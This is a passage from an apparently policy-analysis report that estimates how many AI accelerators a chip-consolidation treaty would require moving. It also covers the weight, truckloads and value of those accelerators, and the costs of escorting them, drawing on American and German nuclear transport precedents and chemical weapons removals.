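| 0.65 | 7% | 18% | 21,000 | 1,200 |
| 0.8 | 16% | 32% | 58,000 | 1,800 |

The result depends heavily on the exponent a, which no published study appears to have fitted to AI clusters. The six largest H100-generation clusters listed by Air Street Press allow a crude estimate. The largest, Colossus 1, has 200,000 chips, and the sixth, a German supercomputer, has 23,536. Six clusters are at least as large as the German one, and one is about 8.5 times as large, which implies an exponent of about 0.8 (the logarithm of 6 divided by the logarithm of 8.5). Without Colossus 1, the other five give about 1.6, so six data points are too few to settle the value of a.

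An exponent of 0.8 seems too high given the ownership figures. It would put 16% of the world's capacity in clusters under 1,000. Of the 29% of capacity that the five big companies do not own, China accounts for roughly 10 points and Elon Musk's xAI for about 3. That leaves some 16% for everybody else, including large cloud firms such as CoreWeave. So 0.8 could be right only if the five big companies and the Chinese firms also have a lot of small sites. They may have some, since cloud companies keep servers in many cities to be near their customers, but probably not that many.

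At the other extreme, Kokotajlo, of the team behind Plan A, estimates that 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres. If "large" means more than 1,000 H100-equivalents, the matching exponent is about 0.35, but it is unclear where he would draw the line. The cases below use 0.5 and 0.8 as the ends of the range and 0.65 as a working value, which is only a guess between the two.

The other two inputs, M and m, matter less. Raising M to 1.4 million, the size xAI plans for its newest site, would lower the working share for clusters under 1,000 from 7% to about 6%. MIRI's later memory test for covered clusters would lower m to about 9 for owners of H200s, but even with the highest exponent, that would raise the small-cluster share only from 16% to 17%.

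The memory test affects older chips more. An A100 has less than a third of an H100's speed, so under the 2025 wording an owner needed 51 of them to exceed the limit. Now 17 are enough if each has 80 gigabytes, the usual size in later models. Researchers still use A100s heavily. Air Street Press projects more than 15,000 mentions of them in research papers in 2026, compared with fewer than 10,000 for the H100 and H200. Many university clusters that were below the limit in the first version would therefore presumably have to move under the second.

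### The four cases

Applying these shares to 26 million physical chips gives the small-cluster and mid-size cases. This assumes that small clusters have the same mix of chips as the world as a whole. If small owners have mostly H100s or older models, they need more chips for the same capacity. At one chip per H100-equivalent, both counts would be about a fifth higher.

| Case | Low (millions of chips) | Working figure | High | Working figure after a year's delay |
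|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-cluster | 0.7 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| Mid-size | 2.5 | 4.7 | 8.4 | 5.5 |
| Withdrawal of China | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 to 9 |
| Withdrawal of the United States | 15 | 18 | 21 | 32 |
| Whole-stock | 22 | 26 | 30 | 46 |

On the working figures, the MIRI draft would require moving about 1.8 million accelerators from some 21,000 sites, an average of fewer than 90 chips per site, or about eleven servers. If Kokotajlo is right, the number of chips falls to around 270,000. Even the most favourable assumption leaves more than 2,000 sites.

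In the mid-size case, clusters of 1,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents would also move. This would add nearly 3 million chips from only about 1,200 sites, more than doubling the load. Chips concentrated at a few sites are the easiest to monitor in place, because one team of inspectors and one set of cameras covers thousands of them. There is a good case for leaving these clusters where they are, but a government planning its escorts could not rule out having to move them later, because the secretariat may ask for further consolidation.

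China's 10% of the world's capacity is about 3 million H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips is larger, because many of the chips China could legally buy were deliberately made slow. An H20 has about 15% of the H100's capacity, and Huawei's 910B, the Chinese chip with the largest estimated sales in 2024, has about 35%. The Nvidia models made for China and the Huawei chips sold in the first nine months of 2024 already come to about 2 million chips. At half to one H100-equivalent per chip, the total would be 3 to 6 million chips.

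Recent sales could push it towards the top of that range. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that the American government approved exports of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, though not all of them may have been delivered. Smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at about a quarter of what China acquired legally or made itself, would add to the total.

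The American withdrawal case is much larger. The United States has 72% of the world's capacity, about 22 million H100-equivalents, or about 18 million accelerators at the average for chips outside China. The rest of the world has only about 8 million, so no other group of countries has the buildings or electricity to run the American stock. Most of it would have to go to warehouses. The MIRI draft's alternative, making the clusters permanently inoperable, could be done on site, and it is hard to see the government of a country this size choosing anything else.

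The case in which every existing chip moves is mainly useful as an upper limit. Most of the chips are in existing data centres, and there is nowhere else to run them. Moving them all would mean first building a second set of data centres, which would take years.

### What a year's delay would change

If the stock keeps growing 2.6 times a year, it will reach about 81 million H100-equivalents by the autumn of 2027. The number of physical chips would grow more slowly, because each new chip is more powerful. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the capacity of 2 million H100s, or 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip. At that ratio, the 50 million extra H100-equivalents would take about 20 million chips, raising the world total from 26 million to 46 million. The American and whole-stock cases would both grow by about three-quarters. China's count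 depends more on export rules and on whether its new chips are as fast as everybody else's.

In the small-cluster case, the number of chips to move would hardly grow if the largest sites keep growing faster than the stock as a whole. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since 2024, which is a 3.3-fold increase each year. Setting M to 3.3 million in the formula lowers the working share of clusters under 1,000 from 7% to 4.6%, which gives 2.1 million chips in the larger stock, up from 1.8 million. If small clusters kept their present share, the figure would be 3.2 million. Recent ownership figures point towards the lower number, since the five largest owners have been gaining share, but nobody has measured the small clusters directly.

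The number of covered sites might grow faster than the number of chips, because the threshold stays at 16 H100-equivalents while chips improve. A single server with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell B200 chips has about 18 H100-equivalents, which is over the threshold. As firms replace old servers, many that own just one machine would fall under the rule, and each would add a stop for the truck and the inspector.

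A long delay would be much more serious. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues) reports a forecast of about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028, ten times its figure for August 2026. That starting figure of 20 million equals Epoch AI's total for the end of 2025 in H100-equivalents, so the article's figures may measure capacity, and the number of physical chips would then be lower. Either way, moving a whole country's stock would be a job several times larger in 2029 than it is now.

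Even without a delay, new chips may make up most of the traffic. Chipmakers sold about 11 million H100-equivalents in the first half of 2026, or nearly 3 million accelerators a quarter at roughly two H100-equivalents per chip. Each has to travel from a factory to an assembler and then to a data centre, and the MIRI draft would have inspectors track it all the way. If production continued at that rate under an agreement, one quarter's new chips would outnumber all those in the small-cluster case.

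## Weight, volume and value of the shipments

A million accelerators would fill about 640 trucks if technicians removed them from their servers first, and about 2,400 if every server were shipped whole on a pallet. Shipping complete racks would take a number of trucks between those two figures. Taking machines apart adds work at both ends of the trip, and some of the parts may not run again.

### What the equipment weighs

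NVIDIA lists its DGX H100, a server with eight H100s, at 130 kg and 36 by 48 by 90 centimetres. In its packaging, the server weighs 170 kg (NVIDIA, 2023). According to NVIDIA, the DGX B200, which has eight Blackwell chips, weighs 142 kg and is 9 centimetres taller. Lenovo's *Mechanical specifications* lists a slimmer server for the same chips at about 90 kg.

Most Blackwell chips, however, are in 72-accelerator NVL72 racks, which Epoch AI considers by far the most popular form. The 6.2 million chips sold by mid-2026 could fill up to 86,000 of these racks. Each rack of the GB200 version has 18 compute trays with four accelerators each, nine trays of switches that link the accelerators, power shelves, and pipes that carry coolant to the processors (NVIDIA, 2025).

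The server maker HPE lists a weight of about 3,300 pounds (1.5 tonnes) for the newer GB300 version, including coolant. Lenovo, which sells the same design, lists a compute tray at 29 kg, a switch tray at 17 kg and the empty cabinet at 185 kg. The 18 compute trays weigh 522 kg, about a third of the rack. Subtracting the switch trays and the cabinet as well leaves about 640 kg, most of which must be power shelves, pipes, cables and coolant.

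Nvidia's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is even heavier. Hashrate Index puts it at about 4,000 pounds (1.8 tonnes), and Particle.news' *Nvidia Details Vera Rubin AI Rack With 10x Performance-Per-Watt* gives "nearly two tons". It also has 72 accelerators, and it is 13 centimetres deeper than a Blackwell rack, according to GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*. Nvidia says cloud companies including CoreWeave and Google Cloud already run these racks.

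| Equipment | Accelerators | Weight (kg) | Height × width × depth (cm) | Weight per accelerator (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX H100 server | 8 | 130 | 36 × 48 × 90 | 16 |
| DGX B200 server | 8 | 142 | 44 × 48 × 90 | 18 |
| GB300 NVL72 compute tray | 4 | 29 | 4 × 44 × 77 | 7 |
| GB300 NVL72 rack, with coolant | 72 | 1,500 | 250 × 60 × 107 | 21 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 72 | 1,800 | 230 × 60 × 120 | 25 |

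Google and Amazon build TPU and Trainium machines mainly for their own data centres, so they have little reason to publish the machines' weight. Amazon puts 16 Trainium2 chips in a server and links four servers into a larger unit. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 spreads 384 Ascend chips over 12 cabinets and uses four more cabinets for its network. Each of the 12 holds 32 chips, as many as a cabinet of four DGX H100s, so the DGX cabinet is a reasonable stand-in for Huawei's.

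The tonnages below assume Nvidia's equipment for all accelerators, so they could be well off for other makers. The error would matter little if only small clusters had to move, because Google's and Amazon's chips are mostly in very large sites, but it would matter a good deal if the whole stock had to move.

### Racks, servers or accelerators alone

Shipping a rack whole preserves its internal wiring, which is the slowest part to rebuild. Manufacturers already do this: Dell shipped the first GB300 racks to CoreWeave complete. PC Gamer's *Racks packing Nvidia's newest and shiniest AI supercomputer Blackwell Ultra cards* reports that Dell builds and tests them beforehand to minimize setup on site.

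To send a rack back out, technicians have to shut it down, disconnect its power and network cables, and drain it. Lenovo ships its racks filled with pressurized nitrogen instead of water. A dry rack can stand −40°C, but one with deionized water in its pipes must stay above 5°C, so draining matters most in winter. Lenovo tells customers to have two 30-litre tanks ready for fresh and used coolant, which suggests that draining removes only about 2% of a rack's weight.

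Moving a rack out of the building can be harder than disconnecting it. Oracle's *Receiving, Unpacking, and Access Route Requirements* for one of its database racks calls for floors, lifts and pallet jacks that can bear 1,134 kg, and ramps no steeper than 6 degrees. A GB300 rack weighs a third more than that. HPE sells a ramp for rolling such racks in and out of their crates, but few owners will have kept the crates.

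It makes sense to ship accelerators in whole racks if they will run again at a new site that has liquid cooling and enough power. An ordinary cabinet that a university filled with servers itself is less suited to shipping whole, because its rails may not hold four 130-kg servers on a bumpy road and the receiving data centre will probably have its own cabinets.

Most small clusters would therefore move as separate servers, each kept in working order with its accelerators, processors and memory installed. Each server is heavy enough to need a lift and at least two people. Technicians label and unplug the external cables, slide the server onto the lift and pack it. At an assumed hour and a half per server, a pair could pack five or six a day. Servers packed this way can also go straight into storage.

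Removing only the accelerators takes more care. Technicians open the case, remove the heat sinks and unscrew eight modules (small boards that each carry one accelerator) from the larger board beneath. Reinstalling the modules requires fresh thermal paste and careful tightening, and can damage the connectors, so this method suits accelerators that will be destroyed or stored for a long time.

This works less well for the rack machines. Lenovo says the ordinary processor in the GB300 is soldered to its board and cannot be replaced separately. A crew in a hurry would more likely pull out the whole tray, which still weighs a third as much per accelerator as the whole rack. Hashrate Index estimates that swapping a tray in the newest design takes about five minutes. Assembling a whole Vera Rubin rack takes about two hours, compared with two days for the previous generation.

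### What fits in a truck, a container and an aircraft

Weight and floor space both limit how much a truck can carry. An American articulated truck may weigh up to 36 tonnes in total, which leaves about 20 tonnes for cargo. Its 53-foot trailer is 16 metres long and 2.5 metres wide inside, enough for 26 standard pallets in one layer. The figures below assume that pallets are not stacked, because owners of fragile machines might not allow it.

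Oracle's clearances imply that a shipping pallet adds about 63 centimetres to a rack's width, 39 to its depth and 14 to its height, so a crated GB300 rack needs about 1.23 by 1.46 metres, and 20 would fit on a truck's floor. But with 100 kg of packaging each would weigh about 1.6 tonnes, and the truck would reach its legal payload at 12 racks, or 864 accelerators. Weight is an even tighter limit for Vera Rubin racks, of which a truck could take only ten.

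European trucks can usually carry around 24 tonnes but have shorter trailers. Each would take 15 GB300 racks, and weight would still be the limit.

Floor space limits how many servers a truck can carry. If two packed DGX H100s share a pallet, 26 pallets carry 52 servers, or 416 accelerators, and weigh less than 9 tonnes. Stacking the pallets two high would double the load to 832 accelerators at just under 18 tonnes, still within the legal payload. Packaging therefore affects the number of trucks more than any road law does.

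Packing servers four to a cabinet makes better use of the trailer's height. With four DGX H100s, a frame like Lenovo's, and some switches and power strips, each cabinet would weigh about 750 kg, or 850 kg crated. A trailer would fit twenty crated cabinets, which would hold 640 accelerators and weigh 17 tonnes.

Accelerator modules are so small that the number a truck can carry depends almost entirely on their boxes. If each module weighs 5 kg with its heat sink and box, and a pallet holds 60 boxes, a truck would carry 1,560 modules with a total weight of about 8 tonnes. Tighter packing could raise the number several times. If packed GB300 trays weigh 40 kg each and a pallet holds 12, a truck would carry 1,248 accelerators.

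A 40-foot shipping container would hold only nine of these racks, in single file, because its inside width is about 2.35 metres, 11 centimetres too narrow for two Oracle-sized crates side by side. Even the taller "high-cube" type has a door only about 2.58 metres high. A GB200 rack, which is 2.3 metres tall according to GIGABYTE, would pass through on its pallet, but HPE's 2.5-metre GB300 rack would be too tall on its pallet.

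A large freighter such as the Boeing 777F carries about 100 tonnes, with 27 pallets on its main deck. Each pallet holds two crated racks, so floor space would limit the load to 54 racks. If slimmer crates let four racks stand on a pallet, the aircraft would reach its weight limit at 62. Handlers can stack servers and modules two layers high under a net, so weight limits those loads.

| Load | Accelerators per truck | Accelerators per 40-foot container | Accelerators per large freighter |
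|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 racks | 864 (weight) | 648 (floor) | 3,900 (floor) |
| DGX H100 servers | 416 (floor) | 320 (floor) | 4,700 (weight) |
| H100 modules | 1,560 (floor) | 1,200 (floor) | 18,700 (weight) |

The words in brackets show which limit the load reaches first. Full loads are the best case. In the small-cluster case, the average site has about eleven servers, which would take up only six of a truck's 26 pallet places.

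### What a load is worth

Nvidia's chief executive said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million chips of the H100 generation for about $100 billion, which works out to $25,000 each. Complete servers cost more per chip. Epoch AI cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, that the largest cloud companies paid about $190,000 for an eight-chip H100 server in 2025. Public price listings were closer to $280,000. The midpoint of these two prices is about $240,000, or $30,000 per accelerator.

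Reports of rack prices also vary. HSBC put a GB300 rack at $3 million, while Apple reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million each, perhaps because it buys far fewer than the cloud companies. For a Vera Rubin rack, *Nvidia Vera Rubin First Look* (2026), a blog post about a CNBC report, gives a price of $3.5 million to $4 million.

| Load, at new prices | Price of one | Price per accelerator | Full truckload | Price per kg, packed |
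|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 module | $25,000 | $25,000 | $39 million | $4,700 |
| Eight-chip H100 server | $190,000 to $280,000 | $24,000 to $35,000 | $10 to $15 million | $1,100 to $1,600 |
| GB300 rack | $3 to $4 million | $42,000 to $56,000 | $36 to $48 million | $1,900 to $2,500 |
| Vera Rubin rack | $3.5 to $4 million | $49,000 to $56,000 | $35 to $40 million | $1,800 to $2,100 |

A rack is worth about as much per kilogram as smartphones. An $800 phone that weighs 400 grams in its box is worth $2,000 a kilogram, and freight companies move phones by the truckload every day. Cash is worth far more, about $20,000 a kilogram in $20 bills, because a banknote weighs about a gram.

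A thief would also find most of this equipment awkward to sell. Moving a rack takes a forklift, and running it takes special cooling and more than 130 kilowatts of power. Loose accelerators would be easier to sell because a buyer can put them into any matching machine, and they are worth at least twice as much per kilogram as servers.

These prices are for new equipment, but most of the equipment shipped would be used. Epoch AI estimates that an Nvidia AI chip typically lasts three to six years. If value falls in a straight line to zero over five years, an H100 bought for $25,000 at the start of 2024 would be worth about $11,000 in October 2026. With a three-year life it would be nearly worthless by then, and with a six-year life it would be worth more than half its price.

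The price of new chips is a check on the value of used ones. Epoch AI puts the price of a Blackwell chip in a GB300 system at $38,000 to $49,000. The chip is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so this is around $17,000 for each H100's worth of computing. A used H100 should sell for less than that unless new chips are hard to get. Shortages do occur, and they can keep the price of old chips high for a long time.

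Even new H100 servers became cheaper as the design aged. SemiAnalysis estimated that one cost about $270,000 in May 2023 and that the largest buyers paid $190,000 in 2025. Some of that 30% fall may reflect those buyers' discounts. The A100, the previous generation, sold for around $10,000 in 2023, and if depreciated over five years, most of those chips now have little book value.

Depreciation lowers the price of a load but not its computing capacity. An H100 is as fast in 2026 as in 2023, so a truckload of old servers may be very useful to a state that wants to train a model in secret, even if it is worth little to a thief. Newer loads are more expensive and more powerful. The 864 accelerators in a truckload of GB300 racks have the capacity of about 2,200 H100s, and at full speed they would take less than six days to reach the amount of training computation that the MIRI draft bans.

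### A university cluster of 1,000 H100s

Suppose a university has 1,000 H100s, the largest cluster that counts as small. The chips are in 125 eight-chip servers, four to a cabinet, which fill 31 cabinets and leave one server in a 32nd. The university must send the servers to a data centre that will run them in its own cabinets.

The 125 servers weigh 130 kg each, or 16.3 tonnes in total. Packing brings this to 21.3 tonnes, more than one truck may carry. At two servers to a pallet, they need 63 pallets. Switches, cables and storage machines might add eight pallets and 3 tonnes, for a total of 71 pallets and 24 tonnes. Two trucks could carry the weight but have only 52 pallet places, so the load needs a third truck unless the haulier agrees to stack the pallets.

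If two people spend the assumed hour and a half on each server, the work takes 375 person-hours before anything leaves the building. A team of six would need about eight working days, and the team at the receiving end would probably need about as long. If the university threw away the original boxes, it also has to find 125 that can each protect a 130-kg machine on the road.

At $240,000 a server, the cluster cost $30 million, so each of the three trucks would carry about $10 million of equipment at new prices. If the university bought the cluster at the start of 2024, straight-line depreciation over five years leaves it worth about $13.5 million, or $4.5 million per truck. Depreciated over three years, the whole cluster would be worth $2.5 million, and over six years about $16 million.

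If the university shipped the filled cabinets instead, all 32, plus perhaps four for the network, would fit in two trucks. If the chips were going to be destroyed, technicians could remove the 1,000 modules and load them on 17 pallets, which would weigh about 5 tonnes in total and fill two-thirds of one truck. The chips would be worth $25 million at new prices, or about $11 million after depreciation.

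A thousand of the newer Blackwell chips need 14 GB300 racks and two trucks, and would cost about $49 million new. But they have the capacity of about 2,500 H100s, so the cluster would be over the 1,000-H100 limit and might be allowed to stay where it is.

### Totals per million accelerators

The table gives the totals for a million accelerators, using the loads worked out above and the middle of each price range.

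| How the accelerators travel | Packed weight (tonnes) | Full truckloads | Value when new |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 racks | 22,000 | 1,160 | $49 billion |
| Vera Rubin racks | 26,000 | 1,390 | $52 billion |
| Cabinets of four H100 servers | 27,000 | 1,560 | $30 billion |
| H100 servers on pallets | 21,000 | 2,400 | $30 billion |
| GB300 compute trays | 10,000 | 800 | $43 billion |
| H100 modules | 5,300 | 640 | $25 billion |

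The 1.8 million accelerators in the working version of the small-cluster case would take about 4,300 full truckloads to move as servers on pallets, or 2,200 if the pallets were stacked.

The freight industry routinely handles this many shipments. The existing stock of about 26 million accelerators reached its present sites as commercial cargo, nearly all of it since 2022. At 1,160 to 2,400 truckloads per million accelerators, the last leg to the data centre took between 30,000 and 62,000 truckloads, an average of 17 to 36 a day worldwide since the start of 2022. Shipments have increased over that time, and one quarter's new accelerators would now fill about 3,500 trucks if they all came as racks.

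Moving the small clusters would thus take about as many trucks as a few months of normal deliveries, but the trips would be less convenient. Factories ship full loads of identical machines in fitted crates, and Nvidia counts more than 350 factory sites in the Vera Rubin supply chain. The small clusters are spread over about 21,000 places, with a few pallets at each and often no crates for the servers.

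## What states spend on guarding nuclear shipments

A government could hire trucks from the freight industry to move the small clusters, but it would have to find escorts elsewhere. Nuclear shipments are the best guide to what escorts cost, because states have guarded them for decades and have published part of the bill. The United States keeps a permanent force to guard them, while Germany instead calls in ordinary police officers for each shipment of nuclear waste. Both states would pay for most of the people and equipment even if nothing moved.

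### The American escort force

The US Department of Energy's Office of Secure Transportation moves nuclear weapons, their components, plutonium and enriched uranium between the plants and laboratories that make and maintain the country's arsenal. It uses specially built tractor-trailers escorted by armed federal agents, and a control centre in Albuquerque, New Mexico, tracks the convoys.

Congress pays to guard US nuclear shipments through a budget line called Secure Transportation Asset. According to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the line came to $448.8 million in fiscal 2026, 27% more than in 2025. The department has requested $587.1 million for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026.

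| Secure Transportation Asset ($ million) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (request) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing a new trailer | 103.6 | 130.5 | 195.8 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and agents' equipment | 59.7 | 71.0 | 148.3 |
| Training, security and safety | 23.9 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| Buildings, communications and computing | 40.1 | 55.0 | 54.4 |
| Programme management | 8.9 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Pay and benefits | 87.7 | 115.2 | 109.2 |
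| Travel | 6.9 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| Other staff expenses | 23.5 | 26.1 | 26.6 |
| Total | 354.2 | 448.8 | 587.1 |
| Federal staff (full-time equivalents) | 492 | 502 | 506 |

The total for 2026 is $894,000 per member of staff. This overstates what an escort costs because it includes spending on a new trailer that is not yet on the road. Without the trailer, running the present service cost $318 million, or $634,000 per person, including $229,000 in pay and benefits.

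The staff figure includes pilots, emergency managers and office workers as well as agents, and the department does not say how many are agents. Assuming 300 to 400 of the 502 were agents, the running cost would be $0.8 million to $1.1 million a year per agent.

Estimating the cost per shipment takes more guesswork, because the budget doesn't give the number of convoys or miles. If the office ran 200 convoys in 2026, each would have cost $1.6 million on average, or $0.8 million if it ran 400. The travel budget was only $8 million, which is $40,000 per convoy for 200 convoys and $20,000 for 400. The average cost is about 40 times the travel cost, whatever the number of convoys.

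Travel spending only roughly measures what one more trip would add. It includes training trips and oversight, which make it too large, but leaves out fuel, overtime and wear on the vehicles, which fall under other headings. Suppose, generously, that a quarter of the pay and a quarter of the money for vehicles and equipment also depended on the number of trips. Together with travel, that would be about $55 million, or 17% of the running cost, and the other 83% would not depend on the number of trips.

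### Why the budget keeps rising

The 2027 request is $138 million above the 2026 budget, but the office would gain only four staff. Of the increase, $64 million would replace a 737 that is about 40 years old, and $65 million would go to the new trailer.

The Mobile Guardian Transporter will replace the trailer that now carries the cargo. By the end of fiscal 2026, Congress had provided about $860 million for it, and the department expects to complete the first production unit in 2029. Spending through 2031 would reach $1.87 billion. The department wants the trailer to protect its cargo in a crash, meet the safety rules for nuclear explosives and delay anyone who tries to break in. Engineers have to solve these problems only once, however many trips the trailers make.

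Staffing is the other constraint. Some agents reach the mandatory retirement age, others leave earlier, and the Department of Energy acknowledges that it has trouble hiring and keeping enough agents to replace them. In 2026 it gave agents a 10% pay supplement on top of a 3.8% rise for law enforcement officers. Even so, it expects the pay bill to fall by 5% in 2027 because junior agents will replace more expensive senior ones.

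Candidates also take a special course, part of it at the federal government's law enforcement academy. Serving agents keep training in shooting, driving and spotting surveillance, and they fight mock battles against other teams. Doctors monitor them for as long as they hold the job. Much of this spending continues when there is nothing to escort, and a government that suddenly needed twice as many agents could not hire them already trained.

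The department accepts such costs because a stolen nuclear weapon could kill a very large number of people. The guards therefore have to be strong enough to withstand the worst attack that planners consider credible, even though an attack on any given trip is very unlikely. The department reports that it has lost no cargo since the service began in 1974. The guards may be the reason, but the record would be the same if nobody had ever seriously tried to rob a convoy.

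### Gorleben: 20,000 police for one train

German energy companies used to send spent reactor fuel to France for reprocessing, and Germany had to take back the waste. It came in Castor casks, steel containers that weigh about 120 tonnes when full. Twelve transports brought 108 of them to a store at Gorleben in Lower Saxony between 1996 and 2011, according to *Ein Großprojekt geht zu Ende* (2011) by GNS, a German nuclear services company. For the last transport, in November 2011, eleven casks travelled more than 1,000 kilometres by train and then the last 20 or so by road (GNS, *Letzter Transport mit hochradioaktiven Abfällen aus La Hague erreicht Gorleben*, 2011).

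The transport of November 2010 involved one of the largest police operations in the history of the Federal Republic. *Transport eines Castorbehälters mit hoch radioaktivem Müll in das Zwischenlager Gorleben* (Niedersächsischer Landtag) gives the figures that Lower Saxony's government reported to the state parliament. The state commanded 11,836 state police officers, 5,091 of its own and the rest from other states. More than 8,000 federal officers guarded the railway. The train and trucks took about 68 hours to cross Germany, and blockades stretched the police operation from the planned four days to five. Preparing for such a transport regularly took several months.

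The federal officers worked 677,306 hours, according to the government's answer in Deutscher Bundestag's *Polizeieinsätze bei Protesten gegen Atom-Transporte* (2011). That is about 85 hours each, and some had to stay on duty for up to 28 hours at a stretch. The government could not say what this cost, because the money came from the federal police's ordinary budget and nobody recorded it separately.

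Lower Saxony's interior ministry, the Niedersächsisches Ministerium für Inneres, Sport und Integration (2009), listed what it spent on the transports of 2003, 2004, 2005, 2006 and 2008. Each transport cost between €19 million and €25 million in payments to other states, extra staff costs, buildings, food and equipment. If those trains carried as many casks as the one in 2011, the cost was about €2 million a cask.

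These accounts omit much of the cost. Officers from Schleswig-Holstein, the state to the north, worked 56,196 hours on the 2011 transport. The state gave its parliament a preliminary figure of about €450,000 for the deployment. That comes to about €8 an hour, far below a police officer's wage, so it must leave out ordinary pay. Each officer also returned with between 45 and 100 hours of overtime to take as time off, which later left the state with fewer officers for other work.

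Counting all the police hours gives a much larger sum. At an assumed €60 an hour, including pensions and overheads, the federal officers' time in 2010 was worth about €41 million. If the state officers also averaged 85 hours, theirs was worth about €60 million. The total would be roughly €100 million, or about €9 million for each of the train's eleven casks.

The risk of theft cannot explain the number of officers, since a 120-tonne cask is extremely hard to steal. The police were there mainly to keep the route clear. Nearly 50,000 people attended the opening rally in 2010, after the federal government decided to let nuclear power stations run for longer, and some protesters then blockaded the transport. Lower Saxony's ministry wrote that many protesters openly aimed, among other things, to drive up the cost of policing. Protests had also increased the policing of earlier transports. Members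 of the Niedersächsischer Landtag put the March 1997 transport at about 30,000 officers and more than DM 110 million (about €56 million), compared with fewer than 20,000 officers in 1996.

### Jülich to Ahaus: one cask at a time

Germany is moving 152 casks of spent fuel by road from a research centre at Jülich to a store at Ahaus, about 170 kilometres away. Each truck can carry only one cask, and the planners expected the move to take two years, according to a parliamentary question in the Bundestag. The first cask left in March 2026.

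The government of North Rhine-Westphalia, the state that contains both towns, published its police numbers in Landtag Nordrhein-Westfalen's *Castor-Transporte nach Ahaus* (2026). The last column of the table is a new calculation that assumes each officer worked ten hours at the same €60 an hour.

| Transport, 2026 | Police deployed | Value of police time |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | 2,700 | €1.6 million |
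| 21 April | 2,200 | €1.3 million |
| 5 May | 1,200 | €0.7 million |
| 20 May | 1,100 | €0.7 million |
| 7 July | 500 | €0.3 million |
| 8 July | 400 | €0.2 million |

Police numbers fell by 85% in three and a half months, although the cargo and the road had not changed. The state government explains only that the police command in Münster decides each deployment from experience and current information. The police probably sent fewer officers because the protests proved smaller or calmer than they had feared. The Berlin newspaper taz reported that a power fault slowed the second convoy, but the third arrived without incident, according to DPA's *Third nuclear waste shipment arrives in Germany's Ahaus* (2026). The two July transports also ran on consecutive days, so the police could probably reuse much of the preparation.

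If every trip so far carried one cask, 146 remained after 8 July. Moving them with 400 officers a trip would take police time worth about €35 million. It would cost €105 million with 1,200 officers a trip, as in early May, and nearly €240 million with as many as the first transport had. The state government declined to forecast the total and had no figures for overtime. It says the police can handle the transports without neglecting other duties, but a police union had warned that they would tie up thousands of officers for a long time.

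The cost of guarding a nuclear shipment falls on several budgets, so nobody has a strong reason to add it up. After a shipment from Sellafield in England to Biblis in Germany, the German federal government told the Bundestag that the energy industry had paid for the transport, while the federal and state police bore their own costs. It could price only the federal officers' lodging, which cost about €1.8 million for 6,876 single rooms in 236 hotels. The police had booked more rooms than they had officers because officers moved along the route with the shipment and the police could not cancel rooms when plans changed at short notice.

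The federal and state governments have also argued over whether to move the Jülich casks at all. The alternative was to build a new store at Jülich. According to members of the Bundestag who raised the matter, North Rhine-Westphalia accused the federal government of trying to push high costs onto the state. The cost of policing the transport is a reason to build the store instead, but it appears in no building budget.

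### What one more shipment adds

Only some of these costs would grow in step with the number of shipments.

| Cost | Evidence of its size | When another shipment adds to it |
|---|---|---|
| Travel, lodging and food | $8 million a year in the US; €1.8 million in lodging for the Biblis transport | Every time |
| Overtime, fuel and wear on vehicles | 45 to 100 hours of overtime per officer from Schleswig-Holstein; no separate US figure | Every time |
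| Guards' ordinary pay | $115 million a year in the US, including office staff; part of general police budgets in Germany | When the existing guards have no time left |
| Vehicles and aircraft | $71 million in the US in 2026, including agents' equipment | When the fleet is fully used or wears out |
| Control centre, communications and buildings | $55 million in the US in 2026 | Rarely |
| Designing a secure trailer | Up to $1.87 billion through 2031, including the first trailers | Hardly ever |

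Escort costs rise in steps because of the items in the middle rows. While agents have days to spare, another convoy costs little more than fuel, hotels and overtime. Once they are fully booked, the next convoy requires new agents and vehicles, which the state has to pay for all year. The Department of Energy considers its capacity sufficient for its present priorities but weighs transport requests against that capacity, so it probably has little to spare.

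Doubling the number of American convoys would add roughly $55 million to $254 million a year, depending on how many agents and vehicles are idle. The cost would be near $55 million, under the generous allowance above, if there were enough to run the extra convoys. If there were none, it would be near $254 million, or 80% of the present running cost, because the office would need a second set of agents, vehicles and training. Only the control centre, buildings and management could serve both the old and new convoys.

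For a force that has to hire, the cost per person is a better starting point than the cost per convoy. The office's pay, travel and other staff expenses came to $297,000 per employee in 2026, or about $1,350 per working day at 220 days a year. Adding vehicles, training, communications and management raises this to about $2,900 a day. Both figures reflect the pay and training of people who guard nuclear weapons, and a less dangerous cargo would not need guards of that standard.

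The cost of guarding a German shipment depends little on how many casks it carries. In 2010 the police had to hold the same railway line whether the train carried one cask or eleven, so a longer train would have cost them almost nothing extra. Splitting the same cargo into eleven trips could have meant eleven police operations. The July trips to Ahaus suggest that an operation is much cheaper when few people turn up to stop it, but each still took at least 400 officers to move one truckload.

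## What it took to remove chemical weapons

Removing a country's chemical weapons is a closer precedent for collecting AI chips under a treaty than nuclear shipments are, because the collection would also be a one-off job with a deadline. Nuclear shipments recur every year, so a state can keep a standing force for them, or at least a practised police command. Governments carried out three such chemical weapons removals between 1990 and 2016, from West Germany, Syria and Libya. Each had a political deadline and relied on the host country to keep the roads safe.

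### West Germany, 1990

The US Army stored nerve-agent shells at Clausen, a village near the French border. In May 1986 President Reagan and Chancellor Kohl agreed that the shells would leave by 1992. Three years later Washington brought the target forward to late 1990. The stock was somewhat more than 100,000 artillery shells, according to GAO's *Chemical Warfare* (1991), a report by the US Congress's auditors. The shells held 395 tonnes of the nerve agents sarin and VX (Hardenberg (1990), in *Johnston-Atoll*). Their destination was Johnston Atoll, an American island in the Pacific with a new incinerator.

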